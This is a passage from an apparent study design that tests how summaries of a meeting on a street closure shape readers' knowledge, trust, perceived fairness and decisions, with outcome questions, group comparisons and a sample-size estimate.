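| Knowledge of the split | How many of the 20 speakers supported the closure? |
| Knowledge of the arguments | Which of these 12 arguments did speakers make? (Four are invented.) |
| Knowledge of the facts | Has a car hurt anyone on the street in the past five years? |
| Trust in unflagged claims | How likely is the other side's false claim to be true? |
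| Perceived fairness | Did the summary represent your side fairly? The other side? |
| Effect on decisions | Would you approve the closure, and how sure are you? |

The researchers should ask readers for their own views before showing them anything, so that they can compare fairness ratings from readers on each side. For the last question, they should compare each group that read a summary with the group that read the transcript. If a summary's readers reach a different decision from the transcript's readers, the summary has probably changed the emphasis. The flagged summary is an exception, because it adds facts the transcript doesn't contain. To separate the effect of those facts from the effect of changed emphasis, the researchers should give some transcript readers the same correction.

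The trial would need to be fairly large. Each group needs about 15.7/*d*² people to give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* between two groups at the usual 5% significance level. That is 136 people for an effect of 0.34, the size that guided Schmid and colleagues, and about 390 for an effect of 0.2. Four groups of 390 make 1,560 readers, and comparing supporters with opponents within each group would take more. The researchers should also question people again a week later, because a council member may vote on the closure long after reading the summary.
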